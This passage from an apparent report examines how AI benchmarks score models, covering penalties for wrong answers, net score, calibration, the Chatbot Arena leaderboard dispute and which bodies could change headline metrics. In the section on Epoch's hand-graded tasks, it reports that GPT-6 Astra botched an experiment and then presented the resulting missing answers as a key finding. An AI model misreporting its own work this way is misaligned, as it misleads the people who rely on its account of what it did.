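The check wins in the second column, where the model wasn't told about a penalty, so a penalty is enough to reward the method with or without an open rubric. With an open rubric, the check also no longer loses on accuracy, but the method itself was different at L = 0. There the model was told never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. A developer chasing accuracy could do the same under a closed rubric. The third column shows that one system can serve both purposes if it is told the rule, which is useful, but it doesn't show that stating the rule improves a model's knowledge.

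The check also needs three calls to the model in place of one, and the experiment didn't adjust for cost.

The models' ranking also changes from column to column. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy, second on net score when the rule is unstated, and last on net score when the rule is stated. Stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score by 20 points and Opus 4.5's by only seven, presumably because Opus was already declining to answer about a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn against reading the table as a contest between models.

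Stating the rule also changes the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini from the start of this report. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, it left 1.5 percent of the questions unanswered instead of 63.2 percent, and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2. Only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right, so withholding them had been the better choice. Accuracy under a closed rubric had made GPT-5-mini look less knowledgeable than o4-mini.

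### Objections to stating the penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, and Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model might learn to follow stated penalties in tests but still give confident guesses in conversation. A company can partly address this by putting a confidence threshold in the system prompt. But the experiment only tested existing models, so it leaves open whether training with stated penalties would make a model more careful without them. I think this is the most serious gap in the proposal.

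Another objection is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. DARPA's ATIS committee faced the same problem when it guessed that a wrong answer was twice as bad as no answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that evaluators should test a model at several penalties and see whether it adjusts to each.

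That works for a results table, but a leaderboard still needs one number, and averaging over penalties brings the problem back. Take two invented models whose answers stay the same whatever the penalty, and average their scores over penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, or over the matching rewards for abstaining of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Average with penalties | Average with rewards |
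|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.18 | 0.715 |
| Model Y | 67% | 23% | 10% | −0.08 | 0.724 |

X wins by a wide margin in one column, and Y wins narrowly in the other. The two forms reward the same behaviour and rank models identically for any single penalty, but not when scores are averaged across penalties, because a penalty of 9 outweighs the rest while a reward never exceeds 1. Anyone who builds a headline score from open rubrics will have to choose between the two forms.

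Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence and score that. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, which is roughly the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 20 percent of the time has an error of 70 points. Kalai and colleagues object that this is different from measuring how often a model states falsehoods. A model that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence has a perfect calibration error, while one that is always right and reports zero confidence has the worst possible score.

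The objection is sound for calibration error, but other ways of scoring confidence avoid it. Suppose a model reports confidence c, and the scorer assumes it would answer whenever c exceeds the threshold t and collect the reward t otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score on a question is

$$\int_0^c x\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = cx + \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is pc + (1 − c²)/2, which is highest at c = p. Honesty is then the best policy. With a 60 percent chance of being right, a model expects 0.68 if it reports 60 percent and only 0.60 if it claims certainty. Both of the strange models above get 0.5, the same as one that always abstains. One question with a stated confidence thus does the work of many questions with different penalties, provided that the model would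 act on the number it reports.

A scorer can go further and ask the model for a probability for each possible answer. When a model simply abstains, the scorer can't tell whether it had narrowed the answer to two dates or had no idea, though knowing the two dates could help a user a good deal. Probabilities are easy to score over a short list of options, but it is much less clear what the options would be for an essay or a software patch.

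A person who is unsure can also be honest without abstaining, by saying "I would guess 1912", leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the question means. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle such replies. However, each extra category would need its own score and a grader able to recognise it. They cite evidence that language models sometimes grade long, wrong mathematical answers as correct, so a scheme with more categories could reward more elaborate bluffs.

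### Error-sensitive scores already in use

Of the alternative rules, net score is the best established inside a laboratory. Kalai and colleagues take it from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls it the key metric on three tests of factual recall. On one of these, Anthropic's internal set of hard questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1 percent right and was unsure of 12.9 percent. That leaves 27 percent wrong and a net score of 33.

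The Fable 5.1 card shows why it is useful to report net score alongside accuracy. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy is therefore higher, but its net score is slightly lower, by an amount within the margin of error.

The card's executive summary gives this net-score finding one sentence, in the paragraphs on alignment. The details are on page 122, in a section on honesty rather than in the capabilities chapter, which starts on page 166. The card therefore treats net score as a measure of character more than of ability.

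Net scores also depend on the effort setting, which controls how long a model works on an answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's card, thezvi writes that higher effort often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Developers tend to quote their best results at high effort, so those results may come from the setting at which a model is least cautious.

*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) is a news article with an honesty figure in its headline. The 92 percent apparently comes from MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. The article reports that Anthropic also recorded correct answers, errors and abstentions on four tests, but the headline doesn't mention them.

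Artificial Analysis gives errors more prominence, since AA-Omniscience ranks models by net score. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 at 57 percent accuracy and an 86 percent hallucination rate. The model therefore answered 37 percent of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43), for a net score of about 20.

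AA-Omniscience was also one of ten tests in version 4.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, so the headline score included a penalty for errors, but the penalty had limited effect. GPT-5.5 scored 60 on that version, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 57, although their hallucination rates were lower, at 36 and 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier ranked first on the index despite a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.5. This resembles the ten-test example in the theory section, where one test with a penalty barely changed the incentive to guess.

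Calibration error has had the least success. Humanity's Last Exam has published it from the start, and in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70 percent and accuracy below 30 percent. Despite these high errors, accuracy remained the primary metric. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 lists the exam under agentic search, where a model can look things up, so the exam now partly tests research skill.

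### Grading work by hand

Headline scores now use human judgement more than they use penalties for errors. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people compare the results with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the index's headline metric, the automation rate, as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice its figure for GPT-6 Astra. The grading of each project is binary, so a deliverable that misleads the client counts the same as an honest note that the job was too hard.

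Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used a less binary method. They gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standards for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria. Hong and colleagues call this a failing mark because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

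The next round came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Under a stricter rule that counts only tasks done to the employee standard, both models score zero.

A gap of 17 points is too large to ignore, but it comes from a small number of tasks at one organisation. Other tests of professional work give different results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering. The choice of tasks may therefore explain as much of Epoch's gap as the hand grading does.

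Hand grading is slow, and the obvious way to speed it up is to use models as graders. Hong's results are a reason for caution, because the models rated their own output above better work by people.

Epoch's zero also partly reflects which tasks were included. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping a solved task keeps a test informative, but it also means a model can take over part of the job without its score going up.

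## Who could change the scoring of frontier models, and what stands in the way

When ARPA's programme manager dropped the double weight on wrong answers in 1993, the new rule applied to every contractor in the ATIS tests. Nobody has such authority over frontier models. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace where that authority came from and who inherited it in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers at large technology companies and DARPA and NIST staff who introduced formal evaluation. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues for mentions of five approaches to AI.

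### From DARPA to industry

Until the mid-1980s, DARPA gave a few university laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often couldn't judge the work, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". According to Koch and Peterson, Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest instead in 1985. DARPA would choose the task and the measure, the most accurate system would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. Charles Wayne organised the first contest two years later.

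Their claim that BBN's statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon in that contest oversimplifies what the documents show. The two systems took different tests, so the scores couldn't settle which was better. The 1988 contest, with five more teams, better supports their main point that a crude common score ended an argument that years of debate had not.

Their claim that benchmarking concentrated authority over progress rests mostly on the interviews. Kenneth Church, who had run language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters". They add that the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Their counts of papers show work on neural networks taking off in 2013 while the other approaches stagnated. But those counts track methods and would look much the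 same if neural networks had simply worked better.

In a more direct count, described in an AIhub interview, around 12 of about 400 institutions that create datasets accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. This still only shows who supplies the data, and a company can own a popular dataset without having had any say in how people score models on it.

A later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which favors large networks, and these networks are so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge them in any other way. If that is right, scoring by accuracy can persist without a funder to enforce it.

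Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) offers a hypothesis about why researchers tolerate this arrangement. The historian Theodore Porter found that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis only after political pressure cast doubt on its judgement. Campolo thinks speech researchers did something similar after Pierce's attack, and that benchmarking "pacifies" conflicts within a field because rival camps can compete on a score without agreeing on a theory. On this view, a proposal to penalize wrong answers is unwelcome partly because it reopens an argument about how serious mistakes are. The ATIS committee had that argument, and its programme survived.

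In *Position*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argued that a single dominant way of judging research causes researchers to abandon ideas whose value appears later. A new method has to compete on tests and software that others have spent years tuning to the old one. They cite neural machine translation, which researchers tried in 1997 but which didn't beat statistical systems until after 2014. Benchmarks can't explain the whole delay, because computers in 1997 were also far too slow for the method, as they partly acknowledge. Their example of the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, weakens their argument. A reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference that reviewed it accepted it even though it didn't claim to beat existing methods.

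They point out that whether a program translated a sentence correctly has the same answer no matter who runs the test, but judging whether a system is safe enough requires people to agree on criteria first. People also have to agree on the penalty for a wrong answer, so better measurement alone won't settle it.

### Developers and benchmark authors

Developers have the most freedom to change the scoring because they choose which tests to run, at what settings, and which number to put first in the announcement. Any of them could lead with net score at its next release, but it would give up a flattering figure and an easy comparison with rivals. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) calls the benchmarks that developers highlight "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than measurement.

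In April 2025, Meta entered a Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public vote for the better of two answers. The operators said that the model had been customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly available version and announced that they would change their policies.

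Benchmark authors set the scoring rule for their own test before anybody has results to lose. But they want people to use the test, and developers can ignore one that makes their models look bad. As a compromise, Humanity's Last Exam reported calibration error alongside accuracy in 2025. Authors also can't control which figures others quote, as happened with SimpleQA.

A penalty for wrong answers also magnifies the effect of faults in the reference answers, which benchmark authors have to fix. Because of SimpleQA's faulty questions, a flawless system might score only about 97 percent on accuracy. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same system would score 0.972 − 9 × 0.028, or 72 percent.

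*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to draft US guidance, reports that errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, made agents look overconfident. An agent that solved a task and was sure of it could still be marked wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

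### The Leaderboard Illusion

Outsiders have challenged the rules of Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

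"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of Chatbot Arena, found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Access to the leaderboard's data was also unequal. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 percent combined. The leaderboard's operators had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

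Arena data is valuable because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating when one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely.

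In its reply, Arena disputed several of the findings. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Arena also argued that the training experiment revealed little about human votes, because ArenaHard uses a language model as judge. It rejected a simulation in which private testing raised a rating by 100 points, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

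Arena's figure is plausible. For a model evenly matched with its opponents, the standard error of a rating after n votes is roughly

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is about 6 points for 3,000 votes. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies, the luckiest would look about 13 points too good on average, and the luckiest of 50 about 14. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal of the simulation, adds that this bias disappears as fresh votes arrive.

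But the versions developers test aren't identical. A developer that tries 27 and keeps the one voters like best has made a real improvement, at least by the voters' standard, that a developer with one version cannot make. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes this as part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. The operators seem to be right about the size of the statistical error, but that doesn't answer the complaint about access, since the developers with the most models to test still learn the most about what voters like.

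Arena's operators changed some of their rules. By April 2026, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena treated the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes had come in after its release, and promised a public list of retired models. It still let developers test several versions in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the publication of every private result. Arena thus adopted the changes that burdened large developers least. It has an obvious reason to stop there because it needs those developers' models, though its operators defend private testing on its merits.

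### Index makers, software maintainers and reviewers

The maker of a composite index can change the rankings without anyone's permission, as Artificial Analysis did when it revised its Intelligence Index. An index maker gains attention by measuring something its rivals don't, as Artificial Analysis did in 2025 with AA-Omniscience. But an index maker risks losing readers if its numbers change too often to follow, or if developers start quoting a rival index that suits them better.

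Maintainers of evaluation software decide which numbers appear when somebody runs a test. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a free program that comes with many public benchmarks. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends Inspect and a similar program from Singapore because shared software prevents coding errors and makes results easier to repeat. Each new user makes the default settings more influential. Adding a second number takes the maintainers little work, but changing an existing one would break comparisons and bring complaints. Maintainers could handle such changes as Arena does. It has published its ranking code and, since July 2025, has logged every change to its method.

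Conference reviewers can ask for results that authors would rather not show. In an example from Koch and Peterson, Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, encouraged authors to evaluate their work in several ways. A popular figure at the time plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. Authors who expected to need such a plot had a reason to build systems that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots.

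Reviewers can also help critics get published, as when the NeurIPS conference accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* as a poster in 2025. But reviewers are unpaid and gain little personally by insisting on an extra column, and an author can send the paper elsewhere. They have even less influence over frontier developers. According to Koch and Peterson, OpenAI submits its reports for publication only occasionally, and a company can announce a model without any reviewer seeing the results.

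### Government guidance

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI works with developers to test frontier models. According to the summary in Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the guide advises evaluators to state what they want to measure and why, report the uncertainty in their scores, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. The draft also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.

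The researchers at Princeton University welcomed the draft but noted that it didn't ask evaluators to record a model's confidence in its answers. They also objected that accuracy treats all failures alike, so an agent that returns a result in the wrong format scores no better than one that deletes a company's database. They had run 14 frontier models more than 500 times and computed twelve measures of reliability, such as whether a model gets the same result twice. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. They call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

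A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty in a score more precisely. This helps readers judge whether one model's lead over another is due to chance, but models scored on accuracy still get no credit for answering "I don't know".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026. The guidance goes a little further on the choice of metric, suggesting average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. A company screening job applicants, for instance, might care more about recall if it fears missing a strong candidate, and more about precision if it wants to filter out weak ones. The network also warns that a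 decision to automate grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score, which is much the same compromise that Charles Wayne's programme made on purpose.

Developers still choose which score to headline. If a government institute prescribed one, officials could compare results across companies. But institutes depend on developers for early access to models, and one that prescribed an unpopular score might lose some of that cooperation.

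Regulators in the European Union have more power, because the AI Act is binding. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply. According to the Network's guidance, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means the results hold up outside the test. A regulator could argue that a test of medical advice lacks it if the test scores a dangerous answer the same as no answer. But the code doesn't name a scoring rule, and this chapter is about assessing serious risks, so a developer could satisfy it and still advertise accuracy.

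### Why nobody has DARPA's position

In 1987 DARPA had the money the contestants needed, the right to choose the task, and a neutral government laboratory to do the scoring. Those powers now belong to different organisations. The laboratory, NIST, still exists, and in July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026), much as David Pallett's group did for speech. But NIST describes itself as a neutral party that "does not select which systems to test". It tests only what the owners submit, and it has no grants to withhold from owners who don't take part.

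Frontier developers pay for their own research, so a government has more influence over them as a customer than as a funder. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government procures AI systems. A buyer can refuse a product that comes without the figures it asked for. This may not change public announcements much, since federal agencies presumably account for a small share of a large developer's sales.

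Even DARPA could set the scoring only at the events it ran. An agency with the powers DARPA once had could quickly change the scoring at its own tests, but it could not make anyone else report the result.

### Four routes to a different headline score

Unilateral reporting is the quickest route, because a developer needs nobody's permission. A developer can most simply publish the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions, so that readers can apply their own penalty. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's net score of 33 on Anthropic's internal questions would fall to about −21 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer. However, developers of cautious models have the most reason to publish such figures, and others can leave them out. Even a willing developer may put them far from the headline results, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

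Dual reporting requires giving up less, since the familiar number stays. Benchmark authors can require both scores on their leaderboards, and reviewers can ask for both in papers. Software defaults seem to matter a good deal. COCO's program printed a second score automatically, sacreBLEU did not, and authors mostly reported what the program printed. If Inspect and similar programs printed the share of wrong answers beside accuracy by default, evaluators who left it out would be doing so deliberately. However, adding a second number to a table doesn't change which one is the headline score.

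A changed index does affect the headline, and the size of the effect depends on the weight that penalized tests receive. Suppose that a share w of an index comes from tests that deduct 1 point for a wrong answer, and the rest use binary grading. For a model that can't tell the tests apart, the average penalty is w, so the break-even confidence is w/(1 + w):

| Share of the index with a penalty of 1 | Break-even confidence |
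|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

An index maker would have to put the penalty on every test to give models the same incentive as the original ATIS rule, though putting it on half the index would be enough to discourage wild guesses. The maker can do this in one revision, which makes it the most practical way to change a ranking that people already read. But a developer that drops from first place can quote a different index.

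A public requirement would reach developers who would never volunteer. It could come from a procurement contract or from regulators who interpret validity to include the harm that errors cause. It would be slower than the other routes, and officials would have to check that companies had complied. It is also debatable whether a government should choose a scoring rule. Requiring developers to publish the counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions avoids most of that problem, because each reader can then choose the penalty for wrong answers.

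### The case against a single authority

A second paper called *Position*, subtitled "Benchmarking Is Broken", goes much further and calls for a unified, quality-controlled framework for testing AI. It compares the current situation to a financial market without credible oversight from agencies like Moody's. The comparison is awkward because companies pay Moody's to rate their own bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis Moody's gave its highest rating to many mortgage securities that later failed.

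The danger in both cases is capture, in which an authority comes to serve those it is supposed to judge. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks serve industry's aims and give large laboratories a structural advantage, although it defends their use. Developers would gain more from influencing a single official score than from influencing any of today's leaderboards, and the largest could afford the most staff to sit on the committees that set it.

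Politicians can also steer a public evaluator. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists work that the US government's AI Action Plan assigns to the agency, including testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks. These tasks came from one administration, and another could reverse them. A scoring rule that NIST controlled might change for similar reasons.

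Officials may also lock in a rule before anyone knows enough to choose it well. The ATIS committee probably overestimated the harm of a wrong answer, but the programme's funder could drop that estimate. A number written into regulations or purchasing rules might last much longer. NIST seemed aware of the risk in 2025, when it published an outline for a standard on testing AI and asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization".

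A uniform score would also suit some users badly. A hospital may want a heavy penalty for wrong answers, while a novelist looking for ideas may want none. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (August 2026) announced draft guidance that helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. For similar reasons, Lotfi and colleagues want several ways of evaluating research to coexist, with protected venues for work that doesn't fit the usual comparisons.

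Variety in testing also causes problems. A small company may lack the staff to design a test, and a buyer can't easily compare two products that were tested differently. Publishing counts would help with both problems, since the hospital and the novelist could start from the same results. Developers would still have to agree on a definition of a wrong answer, which is hard for SimpleQA's short questions and much harder for long responses.
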